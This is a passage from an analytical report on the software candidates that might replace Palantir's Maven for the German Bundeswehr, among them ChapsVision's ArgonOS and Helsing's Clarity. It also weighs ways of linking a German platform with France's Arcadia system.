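According to The Jerusalem Post, the same anonymous source considered the candidates good enough and estimated that they should manage about 80 percent of what is needed within a year. The source was referring to German needs, not to everything Maven does. Those needs may be smaller, since the Bundeswehr doesn't need every function that the Pentagon has paid for.

The figure might refer to a list of requirements. A product that met 80 of 100 requirements would score 80 percent, even if it could not exchange data with NATO. The figure might also mean 80 percent of the databases or 80 percent of the tasks that staff perform. The same product could score very differently on each of these measures.

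Small gaps also add up when a task has several steps. Suppose the software has to import a report, match it to a vehicle, place it on the map, check who may see it and send it to an ally. If each step worked for 80 percent of reports, and the failures were unrelated, only 33 percent would get through all five.

The 80 percent figure is best treated as an insider's rough guess. It is unclear who would measure it or whether anyone has tried, and Reuters did not say whether its source worked for the government, the Bundeswehr or a supplier. A year from November 2026 would also end only a few months after the prototype is due, leaving little time to test it with ordinary staff. Still, the figure suggests that people close to the project are willing to accept less than Maven in return for control over their data, which is a reasonable trade if the missing part is not essential.

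### Almato, Orcrist and ChapsVision

Almato is a subsidiary of the German IT company Datagroup. Its *Newsroom* lists a 2025 trade-magazine award for Almato's "semantic data platform", a type of software that organises records by what they describe, much as Palantir's ontology does. The award isn't evidence that the software can handle the work of a military headquarters, and several press articles on the same page are about police software. Even less is public about Orcrist, which the April report described only as a Berlin startup.

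ChapsVision, which is better known, is seven years old and has bought 29 companies, combining their products into a data-analysis program called ArgonOS, according to *Palantir faces growing continental backlash*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. Its chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, called Germany the company's "main focus" for the near future. He wants to enter new countries by buying local firms, so that ChapsVision can be "German in Germany, Italian in Italy". Buying a German firm could give it German staff with German security clearances, but the core software would still come from France.

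ChapsVision's most prominent customer is the DGSI, the French domestic intelligence agency. It won't fully replace Palantir there for some time, because Palantir signed a three-year extension in December 2025. Pierre Lucotte, Palantir's deputy chief in France, said the government had told Palantir that the next renewal would go to a French supplier. A Bloomberg analyst estimated that the contract would be worth at least $100 million to ChapsVision. The choice shows that the French government trusts ChapsVision, but only later use will show whether the DGSI can do without Palantir.

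Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, has reportedly chosen ChapsVision too. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcasters NDR and WDR reported the decision in May, but neither the agency nor the company confirmed it, according to DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026). The BfV wants this kind of software for counterintelligence, counterterrorism and monitoring extremists. Biggs (2026) writes in *Germany chooses EU analytics company over US-based Palantir* that ChapsVision's ArgonOS would connect the agency's own data with public sources and run locally.

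Running the software locally would partly meet Daum's objection to letting industry staff into the national database. The two contracts are good evidence that ChapsVision can satisfy demanding security officials, but much weaker evidence of how its software would perform in a war. An intelligence officer might use ArgonOS to find out who rented the truck, which phone the driver used and whether he had met a known spy. She may have weeks for this, and most of the records won't change in that time. The brigade guarding the bridge needs to know where the truck is now. Its information goes out of date within minutes, some of it comes from radars and drones, and an enemy may be jamming the connection.

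Both jobs require software that connects databases, recognises when two records concern the same thing and controls who can see them. ChapsVision's intelligence work would therefore give it an advantage if the Bundeswehr mainly wants to search its own records, but would help less if the platform must also be used to run a battle.

Noah Sylvia, a researcher at RUSI, told Bloomberg that the quality of products from Palantir's European rivals was an "open question". Loïc Mougeolle, whose French startup Comand AI sells battlefield software, acknowledged that European military software isn't yet world-class.

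### Helsing's Clarity and other German projects

On 11 November the German defence AI company Helsing presented a more direct competitor to Maven. hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) describes Clarity as a platform of AI agents for recognising and assigning targets. AI agents are programs that can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. According to Helsing, Clarity searches large amounts of data for military forces, facilities and positions, and prepares the information for attacking a target with a suitable weapon.

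Helsing promised that Clarity would run on an army's own computers and stay under the army's control. Its technology chief, Robert Fink, helped build Palantir, so the company has someone who knows the rival product. But *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, names no customer and gives no test results. It is also unclear how much work the agents do before a person checks it, which matters more for a product that assigns targets than for one that searches records.

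Palantir responded that neither it nor anyone else could access a customer's data without instructions, or lock a customer out of software running on the customer's own computers. If so, Helsing's promise of local control is less of an advantage than it sounds, though Clarity would still have a European supplier for updates and repairs.

Nobody seems to have confirmed that Clarity is on the Bundeswehr's shortlist. Helsing presented it two months after the reports of 30 tools, though the Bundeswehr may have seen an earlier version. Clarity also seems to focus on targeting, while Germany wants a platform that combines data for many purposes.

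The Bundeswehr has other options for parts of the work. Germany plans to develop Ukraine's Delta system further with Ukrainian partners and test it in the Bundeswehr, hartpunkt reported on 18 November. Delta is already in wartime use and helps units run a battle, but connecting it to old German databases would be a separate job.

The arms company Rheinmetall and Deutsche Telekom are also working on a platform that combines satellite, phone network, drone, radar and camera data to protect power stations, ports and other infrastructure. Telekom is due to start selling it to civilian customers around the end of March 2027, and Rheinmetall says it already runs a forerunner for the Bundeswehr. *Ein Palantir mit deutscher Adresse* (2026), a blog post about the plans, calls "competition for Palantir" a big claim for a product nobody has seen yet. No report seems to list the Rheinmetall-Telekom product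 as a candidate for the Bundeswehr's platform.

| Product or project | Supplier | Main purpose | Link to the Bundeswehr's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almato's data platform | Almato, Germany | Connecting and organising records | On the April shortlist |
| Orcrist's software | Orcrist, Germany | Little public information | On the April shortlist |
| ArgonOS | ChapsVision, France | Analysing data for intelligence agencies and others | On the April shortlist; under review in September |
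| Clarity | Helsing, Germany | Finding and assigning targets | Candidacy not confirmed |
| Uranos KI | Two competing teams, led by Airbus and Helsing | Surveillance for the brigade in Lithuania | Separate project |
| Delta | Ukraine | Running a battle | Separate test planned |
| Multi Threat Protection | Rheinmetall and Deutsche Telekom | Protecting infrastructure | Not reported as a candidate |

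Germany has many companies that want to do this work, but it could still end up with several good products that show the same truck in different places. The Bundeswehr's internal list of AI projects already has more than 400 entries. Unless the new platform can connect at least the most important of them, staff may have yet another system to check.

### Three ways to combine the French and German systems

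Arcadia could become part of a wider European system in which several governments share the same basic software. France might supply the network of field servers and a German company the database tools. The governments would pay for much of the development only once, and French and German headquarters could use the same rules for deciding whether two reports describe the same truck. But Germany would need a vote on the design, access to the code and probably a good deal of work for its companies, and France would have to give up some control.

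The two countries could also combine French and German systems in a joint project, using each for what it does best. The planned agreement with Mistral and SAP is a possible model, because it brings together one company from each country and was meant to include rules for governance and financing. A Mistral language model might, for example, summarise reports stored in the German platform. This would be easier than agreeing on a single system, but someone would have to decide which company fixes a fault when they disagree about who is responsible.

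In the loosest arrangement, Germany would run its own platform and only exchange data with Arcadia. This option fits the leaked notes best, since the officials wanted to protect the national project but accepted the need to share information. Each country could keep working if the other's supplier failed or the two governments fell out. But the two countries would pay twice for development, training and much of the database integration, and they would still have to agree on formats, labels and the meaning of words such as "confirmed".

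This looks like the most likely result for the next few years. Both countries want something to show in 2027, and Germany hasn't publicly chosen a supplier, so there is little time to design a joint system first. If the two governments publish their interfaces, they could still share more of the software later, though that would be much harder once each army had trained thousands of people on its own system.

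The Franco-German Brigade, which has soldiers from both armies, would notice the drawbacks early. Its staff would need both systems, or one government would have to let its soldiers use the other country's.
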